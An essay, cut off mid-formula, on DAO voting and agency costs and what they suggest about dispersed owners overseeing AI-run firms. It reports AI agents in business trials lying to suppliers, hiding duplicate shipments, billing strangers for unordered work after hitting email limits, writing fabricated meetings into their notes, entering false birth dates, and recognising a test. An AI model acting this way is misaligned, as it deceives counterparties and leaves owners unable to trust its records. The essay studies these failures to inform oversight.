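# What DAO Governance Failures Show About Dispersed Owners Overseeing Companies Run by AI Agents

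## DAOs, dispersed owners and firms run by AI agents

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a body whose members decide by vote and whose rules run as programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Members vote with governance tokens, which can be traded and usually carry one vote each. Most large DAOs manage financial software, such as exchanges and lending services that work without a bank or broker. Their members vote on changes to that software and on spending from the treasury, which holds the money and other assets they control.

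The article *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, in the journal Internet Policy Review, traces the DAO to the "decentralized autonomous corporation" that cryptocurrency enthusiasts discussed online a few years after Bitcoin appeared. This corporation was to have tradable shares and pay dividends. DAOs have since faced the much older company problem of how many owners, each with a small stake, can control an enterprise that others run. Their record bears on the newer question of whether many small owners could keep a company to its stated purpose when AI agents manage it.

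### The life of a proposal

Uniswap, an exchange that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, shows how a DAO reaches a decision. A company, Uniswap Labs, built the software, and a separate Uniswap Foundation paid grants and supported the voting. In *UNIfication*, Adams, Ng and Walsh (2025), who led the two organisations, proposed on 10 November 2025 to switch on a trading fee, which required a vote by holders of Uniswap's token, UNI. The proceeds would be used to "burn" UNI, or destroy tokens so that each remaining one represents a larger share of the whole. They also proposed to burn 100 million UNI from the treasury at once, give Labs a budget of 20 million UNI a year, and move most of the Foundation's staff to Labs.

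Uniswap's *Governance Process* (April 2026 version) first requires at least seven days of comment on a public forum. In the forum thread *UNIfication Proposal* (2025), the software firm ScopeLift asked whether the published code was the version that would go live and whether more audits would follow. One commenter doubted that Labs's interests matched the protocol's, pointing out that Labs was a Delaware corporation whose venture investors expected its own shares to gain value. Another thought the text read more like an announcement than an invitation to discuss.

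The next step is a five-day poll, which is nonbinding and free to answer. It needs 10 million UNI in favor. After the UNIfication poll, a two-person committee, advised by a law firm, negotiated the contract between Labs and DUNI, the legal entity that Uniswap's holders had adopted. One member, Hart Lambur, sat on the Foundation's board. The final contract differed from the letter of intent that holders had seen earlier, as Adams and colleagues stated in the binding proposal, so a careful voter had to review the terms again.

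Submitting a binding proposal requires 1 million UNI in votes. Few people own that many, but a delegate can reach the threshold with votes from other holders. A delegate is a person, organization or program that votes on behalf of holders, who keep their tokens, can sell them, and can take their votes back at any time. There is usually a delay between submission and voting, and when it ends, the DAO's program records how many votes each holder or delegate has (Feichtinger et al., 2024, *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*). That moment is the record date, often called a snapshot. Tokens bought afterwards carry no weight in that vote.

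Voting on UNIfication ran from 19 to 25 December. The Block (2025), in *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal*, reported more than 125 million votes in favor and 742 against. Uniswap's quorum, the minimum for a decision to count, is 40 million votes in favor. The proposal received more than three times that number, which was about an eighth of the billion UNI in existence.

A timelock, a compulsory delay between approval and execution, then held the decision back for two days. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) describes this delay as a time for people to check that the waiting instructions match what the voters approved. It adds that a timelock does not prevent an unsafe action by itself. Somebody must notice the fault, and somebody must have the power to cancel. After the two days, anyone may trigger execution, and the program carries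 out the instructions without a manager's approval. UNIfication contained eight instructions, of which five moved tokens or changed settings and three signed contracts in the DAO's name.

Other DAOs arrange these steps differently. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found that in 13 of them only certain trusted members could start a vote. Half of the 48 vote off the blockchain, which is free, but then a small group of signatories usually has to carry out the result. If the signatories do nothing, the decision lapses. A DAO can therefore open its votes to everyone but depend on a handful of people to carry them out, and Madhwal and colleagues warn against judging how open the whole process is from any one stage.

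### Why small owners leave the work to others

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that company directors, managing other people's money, could not be expected to watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners managing their own. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, credit Adolf Berle, a law professor, and Gardiner Means, an economist, with the first systematic study of this problem, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Berle and Means listed the largest shareholders of big American companies and showed that top managers often owned trivial stakes, a pattern known as the separation of ownership and control. Unless they are founders or heirs, the people who run major companies often own a percent or two at most.

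Berle and Means worried more about self-dealing, in which those in control divert the company's money to themselves, than about laziness or luxury. Simple arithmetic, following Ma and Shleifer's reasoning, explains why. Suppose a manager owns a fraction *a* of the company and can spend one dollar of company money on something worth *b* dollars to the manager. The manager bears only *a* of the cost, and so gains from the spending whenever *b* is greater than *a*. A grander office may be worth five cents on the dollar to the manager, so a six percent stake is enough to make it unattractive. A diverted dollar is worth a full dollar, so no stake short of full ownership removes the temptation to take it. Berle and Means concluded that only the law could.

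Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the problem its modern vocabulary. An agency relationship, as Jensen and Meckling (1976) define it in *Theory of the Firm*, is a contract under which one or more principals engage an agent to perform a service and delegate some decision-making authority to that agent. It has three costs:

- monitoring: what the principals spend on watching and restraining the agent, including budget limits, pay policies and operating rules;
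- bonding: what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct;
- residual loss: what the principals still lose because the agent's decisions differ from those that would have served them best.

All three appear in the Uniswap case. ScopeLift's questions about the code were monitoring. Labs' contractual promise not to pursue strategies that conflict with token holders' interests was a form of bonding. The residual loss is whatever holders lose if Labs does something they would not have chosen when fully informed.

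Somebody has to do the monitoring, and for a small owner it seldom pays. Let *s* be the owner's share of the firm, *V* the difference that a decision makes to the firm's value, *p* the chance that this owner's vote settles the matter, and *c* the cost of reading the papers and voting. On money alone, an informed vote is worth the trouble only if

*p* × *s* × *V* > *c*.

An owner with one hundred-thousandth of a firm has $100 at stake in a $10 million decision. The evening it takes to read a services contract and a code audit might well be worth more than that to the owner, even if this single vote were certain to decide the outcome, and the real chance of that is close to zero. Someone with a tenth of the firm has $1 million at stake and a fair chance of swaying the result. A small owner who does the reading also does all the work, while the benefit goes to all the owners in proportion to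 their holdings, so each has reason to hope that another will do it. Economists call the resulting inaction rational apathy.

The formula leaves out duty and conviction, which lead people to vote in national elections even though *p* is tiny. Similarly, an owner who bought into a firm because of its mission may care about the outcome far beyond a share of the profits. These motives raise the value of voting, but they don't make the vote more likely to matter or give the owner a shorter contract to read.

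DAO voting roughly follows the pattern the formula predicts. Voters on the blockchain pay a transaction fee, and earlier research cited by Pahari and colleagues found that the cost per vote is significantly higher for small holders than for large ones. At Uniswap, more voters take part in the free polls than in the binding votes, but the binding votes draw many more tokens. Pahari and colleagues suggest that the free polls allow small holders to take part, while large holders save their effort for the binding votes. They also note that nearly all the DAOs publish a running tally, and holders who see their preferred side winning may not bother to vote.

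Jensen and Meckling emphasized private remedies, such as incentive pay, boards, lenders, disclosure and takeovers, more than the law. A takeover is the most direct remedy for owners' apathy, because a buyer who combines thousands of small stakes has a strong reason to watch the managers. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 of the Fortune 500 companies, 28 percent, lost their independence in the takeover boom of the 1980s. Takeovers are more dangerous in a DAO, because whoever buys a majority of the votes may also gain the power to empty the treasury.

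In principle, a DAO avoids the problem of overseeing managers by having none. In a companion study, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), Pahari and colleagues say the defining difference is that companies recruit managers and entrust decisions to them, while DAOs decide by referendum. UNIfication suggests that this difference shrinks as a DAO's work grows. Software can collect a fee, but developing the software and finding users took a company, and the token holders ended up hiring one.

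### When the manager is an AI agent

An agent-run firm is a business in which AI agents rather than human managers make the day-to-day decisions, such as what to buy, what to charge and whom to contract with. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as placing orders and making payments. The owners and some of the workers can still be people. A few small agent-run firms already operate, and Delaware has drafted but not enacted a form of company for them.

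Such a firm is easy to confuse with a DAO because the word "autonomous" fits both. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Vitalik Buterin (2014), a founder of Ethereum, wrote that a DAO has "automation at the center, humans at the edges" and needs people to do what the program cannot, whereas a true artificial intelligence would be completely autonomous. He used "decentralized organization" for a body in which people make the decisions under rules written in code. Most DAOs today are closer to that. In the UNIfication vote, people wrote the proposal, argued about it and decided, while programs counted the votes, enforced the delay and moved the tokens. A DAO automates its rules and leaves the decisions to people, while an agent-run firm automates the management and can keep traditional rules, such as those for a share register and an annual meeting. A DAO could also own an agent-run firm, and AI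 agents could serve as delegates in either.

Jensen and Meckling had human agents in mind, but most of their framework also applies to AI agents. The owners delegate authority, the agent's decisions may diverge from what the owners want, and monitoring costs money. The reasons for divergence are partly new. A human manager may put their own career and wealth first, while an AI agent may stray from the mission because its instructions were vague, its training left it with other tendencies, or an outsider manipulated it. The people who supply and configure the agent also have interests of the familiar human kind. Ma and Shleifer stress that a remedy has to fit the particular agency problem, and some standard remedies look doubtful here. Share options work on a person who wants to be rich, but it is unclear what the equivalent incentive would be for software. Budget limits, operating rules and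 disclosure should transfer better, and may even work better than they do with people, since a program can log every action and refuse any payment above a fixed sum.

Speed is the other difference. The steps in Uniswap's written process add up to at least 23 days, and UNIfication took nearly seven weeks from first posting to the end of its timelock. An AI agent could make thousands of business decisions in that time. Owners cannot approve them one by one. They can say what the firm is for, check on it, and step in. Put in order, that comes to seven jobs:

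1. State the mission in terms that somebody can check, and watch what the agents do.
2. Vote, in sufficient numbers for the result to mean something.
3. Choose delegates for the votes they will not cast themselves, and replace the bad ones.
4. Keep votes honest, so that nobody can rent them without owning the stake.
5. Protect the money from anyone who borrows or buys a majority.
6. Stop a bad decision before it takes effect or, failing that, sell and leave.
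7. Go to court when the firm's own procedures have failed.

### DAOs as evidence

DAOs have attempted nearly all of these jobs in public. Researchers can often reconstruct proposals, votes, delegated voting power and executed payments from open records, which is why Madhwal and colleagues call DAO governance unusually observable. DAO votes also control real money. The UNIfication vote approved destroying 100 million UNI, worth about $590 million at the price on the day the vote closed.

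There are many DAOs to study, but fewer than the headline counts imply. Tally, a website for DAO voting, listed 7,864 organizations when Madhwal and colleagues collected their data in October 2026. Only 3,234 had ever recorded a proposal, and 54 remained after the researchers removed tests, duplicates and tokens that they could not match to market prices. Pahari and colleagues selected 48 DAOs that had large treasuries and had held at least one vote in the six months before May 2024. This excludes any DAO whose members had all stopped taking part, so the sample probably overstates participation.

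How far the record applies to an agent-run firm depends on what its owners hold.

| | Governance token | Company share | Stake in an agent-run firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs daily business | Software, and whomever the DAO hires | Human managers | AI agents |
| What holders decide | Single changes and payments | Mainly who sits on the board, and major transactions | Depends on the firm's rules |
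| Who the holder is | Usually an address without a name | A person or institution, often through a broker | Depends on whether it is a token or a share |
| Limit on new units | Often none | Set in the company's articles | Set by its legal form or its code |
| Legal protection | Uncertain, varies by place | Company and securities law | That of its legal form, with little precedent for AI managers |

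The largest gap is in the law. Pahari and colleagues note that a few places, including Wyoming, let a DAO register as a legal entity, but that no legal definition is widely accepted. DAOs can also lack rules that shareholders take for granted, such as those that stop a company from voting shares it holds in itself and employees from voting shares they have not yet earned. Pahari and colleagues found one DAO in which treasury tokens were registered to vote and five in which unearned tokens were. Nineteen of the 48 DAOs set no limit on the creation of new tokens, which can dilute existing holders. Berle and Means thought the law was the owners' only enforceable safeguard, and DAOs come close to testing dispersed ownership without it. DAO failures may therefore overstate the danger to shareholders, who can sue to enforce legal duties.

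Pseudonymity makes voting and ownership in DAOs harder to measure, because one holder can control many addresses and an exchange can hold the tokens of thousands of customers at a single address. Only two of the 48 DAOs check who their voters are. Counts of voters can therefore be too high or too low, and measures of concentration can miss a single owner behind several addresses. Customers of an exchange generally cannot vote their tokens, while shareholders who hold through a broker often can vote their shares. On average, more than a tenth of the tokens that belong to outside holders are kept on exchanges, so some holders who seem apathetic are unable to vote.

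Token prices are a poor measure of oversight. In a company, owners can take a falling share price as a warning, and it can attract a takeover. Madhwal and colleagues found that Bitcoin's price movements explained far more of the monthly variation in DAO token returns than any governance feature did. Token holders therefore learn little from a fall in price about whether the DAO is well run. Large price swings also attract traders who have no interest in the DAO's purpose.

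Finally, most DAOs govern software, which is easier to control by vote than a business. Uniswap's voting sites simulate each proposal and show what it would change before anyone votes. Five of the eight UNIfication instructions could be checked this way, and they did exactly what their text said. For the services agreement, the program could record only that the DAO had accepted it. Whether Labs keeps its promise depends on Labs, on people who monitor it, and perhaps on a judge. Most of what an agent-run firm does, from choosing suppliers to treating customers fairly, is more like the services agreement than the fee switch.

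## Stating the mission and seeing what the agents do

Before owners can vote against something an agent has done, they have to know what the firm promised and what the agent did. The firm therefore needs a mission precise enough for owners to recognize a breach, and reports they can check.

Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, shows how easily a company can lack a clearly stated mission. An AI agent called Luna has managed the shop since it opened in April 2026. The shop's website describes it as a place to slow down and promises things that "last a lifetime". But according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. If Luna replaced the art prints with cheap trinkets that sold well, it would follow its instructions but break the website's promise. Owners who objected would first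 have to settle whether the mission was the one on the website or the one in Luna's instructions.

### Three ways to word a mission

The owners of such a shop could try to bind its agent to the promise on the website by writing that promise as a broad purpose, a measurable target or a list of forbidden acts.

| Wording | Example | How an owner checks it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad purpose | Sell things that last | Looks at the whole stock and forms an opinion | The agent can defend almost any stock |
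| Measurable target | Earn 80 percent of sales from goods with a ten-year guarantee | Compares one figure with the sales records | The agent meets the figure and neglects everything else |
| Forbidden acts | Never sell disposable goods or misstate a guarantee | Looks for a single violation | The agent does harm that nobody thought to list |

A broad purpose covers cases that nobody foresaw. If a candle maker turns out to be lying about its ingredients, the shop's targets and prohibitions may not mention candles, but an agent can still work out what a shop that promises care should do. But owners will seldom agree on whether the agent has breached the purpose. Some will see a popular plastic toy as a betrayal and others as a harmless way to pay the rent, and if thousands of them voted on it, most would probably vote according to taste.

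A target takes much less time to check, which matters when an owner's stake is too small to justify an evening of reading. Its weakness is that the number leaves things out. The best evidence of this comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. The target is very clear, since the instructions say the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

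Andon Labs also looked at how the agents earned their money. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it ran three newer models six times each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, and all three lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The competitor matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for. Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its written reasoning showed it had made the number up.

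GPT-6 Astra never lied, and its average balance was within about $1,100 of GPT-6 Sol's. An owner who saw only the balances could not have told which of the two was honest.

The agents' behavior also changed between versions of a model. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six of its games against competing agents, while Opus 5.5 considered such deals about thirty times and never took part. A firm that switches to a new model may therefore behave differently under the same mission, so its owners would want to be told about the switch. The deals also did not always hold. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol suggesting a minimum price and soon selling below it.

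Owners need to prove only one violation to enforce a prohibition, and software can block some forbidden acts before they happen. Two short experiments with real money suggest what a list of rules can do. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven agents had $300, a computer, 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. One agent, running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, reached the limits on its email accounts, then switched to a payment service that emails its own invoices and used it to bill strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered.

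The second experiment was Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models started 15 businesses between them, each with $1,000. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, lists its rules, which included no cold outreach, easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Faisal reports no spam or invented invoices, but the rules may not be the only reason for this, because the models and tools also differed from those in the first experiment.

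Agents can also read rules too literally. GPT-6.2 Astra read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. It sold nothing but still came first because its losses were the smallest. The Qwen agent's invoices show the opposite problem, where a rule limits one channel but leaves another open.

A workable mission probably needs a statement of purpose for interpreting the rest, a few targets that any owner can check, and prohibitions that software enforces where it can. It also needs an order of priority among these. Without one, an agent with a profit target has little reason to honor the purpose when doing so costs money. Whether a court would hold the firm to the mission's text depends on the firm's legal form.

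### Agents in charge of real shops

The best-documented trial began in 2025, when Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to generate profits and avoid a balance below zero. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt 2026) reports that the shop had lost money by the end of the month.

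Most of the losses came from incompetence. Claudius did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discount codes to anyone who pressed for one. An employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering the codes, but it was offering them again within days. An owner who had read only the announcement would have thought the problem was solved.

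Other failures involved false reports. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It described a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked, and an employee there corrected it. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. After staff questioned this, Claudius recorded in its internal notes a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode, and nothing suggests that Claudius was covering up a theft or a loss. But an owner trying to find out what had happened would look in the agent's own records, and those contained the false entry.

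In the second phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes newer models, better tools for tracking customers and costs, and more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a procedure that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set targets such as $15,000 in revenue for the quarter. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and those give up the whole price of an item rather than part of it. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Owners who have one AI agent supervise another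 may face the same problem.

People who happened to be nearby caught the legal mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security job at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire and that the wage was below California's legal minimum. During a muddled vote on what to name the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee had been elected to the job, and the people running the project had to reverse the decision. The same system did worse among strangers at the Wall Street Journal's office, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, as Gardhouse and colleagues report.

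Andon Labs has since moved on to whole shops. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent acts as chief executive and delegates purchasing, customer messages and logistics to other agents, while people do the physical work. At Andon Market, Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, including the surplus candles described in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In August, it moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that somebody had to remind Luna of the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

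The shop has not met its profit goal. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a summary of a reporter's September visit, says the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports losses, though the staff were content. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' café in Stockholm makes fewer than ten sales most days, and that on many days the AI costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

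Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, bought three existing online businesses and handed them to Steve-001, a network of AI agents. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports early results supplied by Skyfall. One business's monthly revenue rose 127.7 percent. Another's was still 3 percent below its level when Skyfall bought it, and the third business was too new to judge. Steve had run the first two for a little over two months, but Skyfall measured the growth over the last quarter in its press release, so some of it may have come before Steve took over.

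Steve's most visible failure was a website update that two agents kept passing back and forth, because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to make the change. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Skyfall limits what Steve may do alone. A program checks each proposed action against a list of rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner could, for example, allow refunds of up to $30 and review anything larger. Such rules are close to a mission written as a list of forbidden acts, and they work best for things software can measure, such as the size of a payment.

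Clear cases of an agent chasing profit against its instructions are hard to find in these trials. The lies to suppliers and the invoices to strangers both served the goal the agents had been given. The closest case came in Make Me a Million-Bench, where Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date in the same trial. For now, owners have more to fear from bad judgment and carelessly worded instructions than from disobedience. Better models will probably make fewer blunders, but they will not fix a gap in the instructions, and a more capable agent could do more damage because of it.

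Each of these businesses belonged to the company running the trial or to a close partner, not to dispersed owners. The owner's staff could see the agent at work and step in the same day. Where the accounts record who noticed a failure, it was usually a customer, a colleague or a stranger who had received an unwanted email. An owner who held one hundred-thousandth of the firm and lived in another city would rarely be any of these.

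### Public records in two DAO votes

DAO token holders are also distant from the business they own, but they can see far more of its records than most shareholders can. Two votes in 2023 show that this access can be of little help.

Arbitrum is a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply. In March 2023 it distributed a governance token, ARB, and its holders received their first proposal within days. The proposal combined the DAO's basic rules with an allocation of 750 million ARB to the Arbitrum Foundation, the body set up to serve the DAO. That was 7.5 percent of all the tokens and worth close to $1 billion. During the vote, it emerged that the Foundation had already lent 40 million of the ARB to a trading firm and converted 10 million into ordinary currency. The Foundation then explained that the vote was meant to ratify decisions already made.

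Anyone could have seen on the blockchain how many tokens had moved and to which address, but holders could not learn from it whether the Foundation was entitled to move them or whether their vote still mattered. A large majority of the votes went against the package. The Foundation then split it into separate proposals, agreed to a four-year release schedule for most of the remaining tokens and published an account of its spending. Holders approved the new versions in April. Oversight worked in the end, but partly because the sum was enormous and the token was in the news, and a smaller payment might well have gone unnoticed.

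In the Tornado Cash vote two months later, the voters misunderstood what they were approving. Tornado Cash is software that hides where money on Ethereum came from. Holders of its token approved a proposal that its author described as working like one they had already passed. But the code also gave the author 1.2 million votes, more than all the legitimate votes combined. The author used them to control the DAO, took tokens from it, and handed control back about a week later through another proposal. Although the code was public throughout the vote, the DAO had no independent check before the vote closed that the description matched the code.

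An agent-run firm could have either problem. An agent might sign a lease and ask the owners to approve it afterwards, or describe a contract without mentioning its most important term. This could happen without bad intent. Claudius described a meeting that never took place, with no apparent plan to gain from the false account.

### What Botto's holders decide

Botto, an AI artist program designed by the German artist Mario Klingemann, has been at the center of a DAO since 2021, and its works have sold for several million dollars. It produces a large number of images and shows a selection to the holders of its token, 350 a week in its early years, who vote for their favorites. The DAO auctions the winner, and the votes also help train the program on what people prefer. Holders also vote on artistic themes, the use of the proceeds and changes to the rules.

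The work is easy to check because anyone can look at two pictures and prefer one without reading a contract or knowing how the program made them. A bad choice leads to one weak auction, and holders don't have to worry that the picture they choose hides a violation such as paying someone below the minimum wage. The Botto case suggests that many small owners can direct an AI system when they see its finished work and can judge it at a glance. But Botto isn't an agent-run firm in the full sense, because the system does not negotiate with suppliers, manage staff or hold the money. Claudius and Luna went wrong at those tasks, whose results are much harder to put to a vote among thousands of people.

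### Who reads the log, and who writes the report

An agent-run firm could give its owners far more information than a DAO does, because software can record every message and payment. The activity log in Delaware's draft law for AI-managed companies would make use of this. Bottleneck Labs had such a record, which included the agents' messages, their written reasoning and all 27,053 tool calls. The Qwen agent had even written down why it regarded the invoices as legitimate. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent when recipients began to complain about the spam.

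The volume of text is one obstacle. A model in Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) over its simulated year. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 3,000 to 5,000 hours to read the output from one vending machine business, which is at least a year and a half of full-time work. Another AI could do most of the reading, but if it runs on the same model, it may miss the same mistakes, as Seymour Cash did.

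A reader also needs to know what to look for. The onion contract would have looked orderly in a log, with quantities, prices and a friendly exchange with the customer. Only someone who knew an obscure law could see what was wrong with it. Andon Labs could identify the lies to suppliers because it compared what each agent wrote with the prices the agent could see. Small owners could not do this checking in an evening, so they would rely on summaries.

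In the current trials, those summaries come from the agent or the company behind it. When someone asked for logs separating Luna's decisions from those of humans, the reply was an essay in the agent's own voice, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. It said that Luna made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and took harder questions to "the Board". That may be true, but readers had no way to check it. Skyfall plans to disclose much more, with public dashboards showing each business's goals, decisions and rule changes. However, it will withhold the businesses' names, so outsiders cannot check the information with customers. Skyfall's press release also says that revenue at its second business has "stabilized" after five years of decline, while Stanciuc reports that it is still 3 percent below the level at purchase. Both can be accurate, but they would give an owner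 different impressions.

Owners would be safer with reports based on records the agent cannot write or edit, such as bank statements, suppliers' copies of invoices, and complaints sent to an address outside the agent's control. Someone other than the agent should choose what to sample and write the summary. Staged tests are less reliable because an agent that suspects it is being tested may not behave as it normally would. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that it was in Vending-Bench, recalled details from the published paper, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was part of the test. The model also placed cautious orders and finished twelfth.

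All this costs money, but much less per owner than if each did the reading alone. If an independent reviewer charges $50,000 a year and the firm pays, an owner with one hundred-thousandth of the firm contributes 50 cents, and no owner can avoid paying a share. But the reviewer must answer to the owners, not to the agent or its supplier, so the owners have to appoint the reviewer themselves, and enough of them have to vote to make the choice theirs.

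## Getting enough owners to vote

Published figures for DAO turnout range from about 1 percent to nearly 10 percent, partly because researchers count different things. Suppose a DAO has a million tokens, 10,000 holders and 500 registered delegates. In one vote, 20 delegates cast 90,000 votes and nobody else votes. Turnout is then 9 percent of the token supply, 4 percent of the delegates and 0.2 percent of the holders. The first figure measures the share of voting power used, and the other two measure the share of accounts that voted. The holder figure leaves out everyone who chose one of those 20 delegates to vote for them.

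### How many vote in DAOs

The newest figures come from a study of 54 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues published in November 2026. They averaged participation over each DAO's 20 most recent completed proposals, or over all completed proposals if there were fewer than 20. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (Meneguzzo, Schifanella and colleagues, 2025) counted every account that had ever voted or made a proposal in 50 DAOs, using blockchain records up to April 2025.

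| Study | What took part | Out of | Median DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhwal and colleagues | Votes cast on an average recent proposal | All tokens | 4.3% |
| Madhwal and colleagues | Accounts voting on an average recent proposal | Registered delegates | 3.2% |
| Meneguzzo and colleagues | Accounts that ever voted or proposed | Holders with voting rights | 4.2% |

The medians are close, but the last one uses the loosest measure of participation. It counts an account as active even if it voted only once, years ago, so the share of holders who take part in any single vote is probably much lower.

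Madhwal and colleagues' mean for the token measure is 9.4 percent, more than twice the median, because a few DAOs have very high turnout. Their delegate figure compares past voters with the current register, which can include long-inactive accounts. Only 25 of the 54 DAOs had completed a proposal in the year before the data was collected. In some of the others, low turnout may reflect abandonment more than apathy.

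Earlier studies also found low turnout. *Slaying the Dragon*, a review by Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), cites one that put turnout at 1 to 2 percent of eligible voters and another that put average participation at 6.3 percent. At Uniswap and at Compound, a lending service, holders usually vote less than 10 percent of tokens. Holders voted about an eighth of all UNI on UNIfication, so turnout was high by DAO standards.

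When turnout is calculated as a share of supply, that supply also includes tokens that holders generally cannot use to vote. In 14 of the 36 DAOs that require holders to register before voting, Pahari and colleagues found that more tokens were held on exchanges and in lending programs than were registered to vote.

### Forty dollars each

Suppose a firm worth $100 million has 50,000 owners with equal stakes. Its AI agent proposes a contract that would waste $2 million, so each owner stands to lose $40. If reading the contract takes an hour, an owner who values that hour at more than $40 would lose by reading it.

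It wouldn't be worth having every owner read the contract either. If each of the 50,000 owners spent an hour worth $40, the reading would cost $2 million, exactly the sum they were trying to save. If only a hundred owners read it carefully, the cost would be $4,000. Far fewer than 50,000 informed voters could defeat a bad contract, but each owner would rather leave the reading to others.

If turnout matched the DAO median of 4.3 percent, 2,150 owners would vote. A majority of 1,076, who would hold a little over 2 percent of the firm, could approve the contract.

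The few who vote in a DAO are seldom a random sample of small holders. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) found that voters with more than 5 percent of the votes on a proposal control 76.2 percent of the voting power in decisions. Meneguzzo and colleagues cite an older study in which 17 of 21 DAO voting systems were each controlled by fewer than ten participants. Balietti and colleagues describe research on 872 DAOs which found that, in 7.5 percent of the DAOs, contributors such as developers and administrators had enough votes on average to decide alone.

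A proposal's author may also influence the vote. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) reports that the proposal author's own choice and the order of the options are both associated with how people vote. Voters may be following the author, or authors may simply be backing the option they expect to win. In an agent-run firm, the agent would probably write most of the proposals, so the owners would have good reason to let someone else settle the wording and the order of the options.

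### Large holders against small ones

In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (Management Science, 2026), Han, Lee and Li set out when a large holder with a lot of money at stake can make up for thousands of absent small ones, and when relying on one goes wrong.

Their model has one large holder, known as a whale, and many small users. A proposal would destroy a fraction *d* of the platform's value but give the whale a private benefit *B*, such as a payment from the treasury. The users all vote against it, so the whale has to buy enough tokens to reach a majority. Let *y* be the share of tokens the whale already owns, *P* the value of all the tokens, and *T* the extra cost of buying the missing votes and later selling the larger holding. The whale passes the proposal if

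*B* > *d* × *P* × *y* + *T*.

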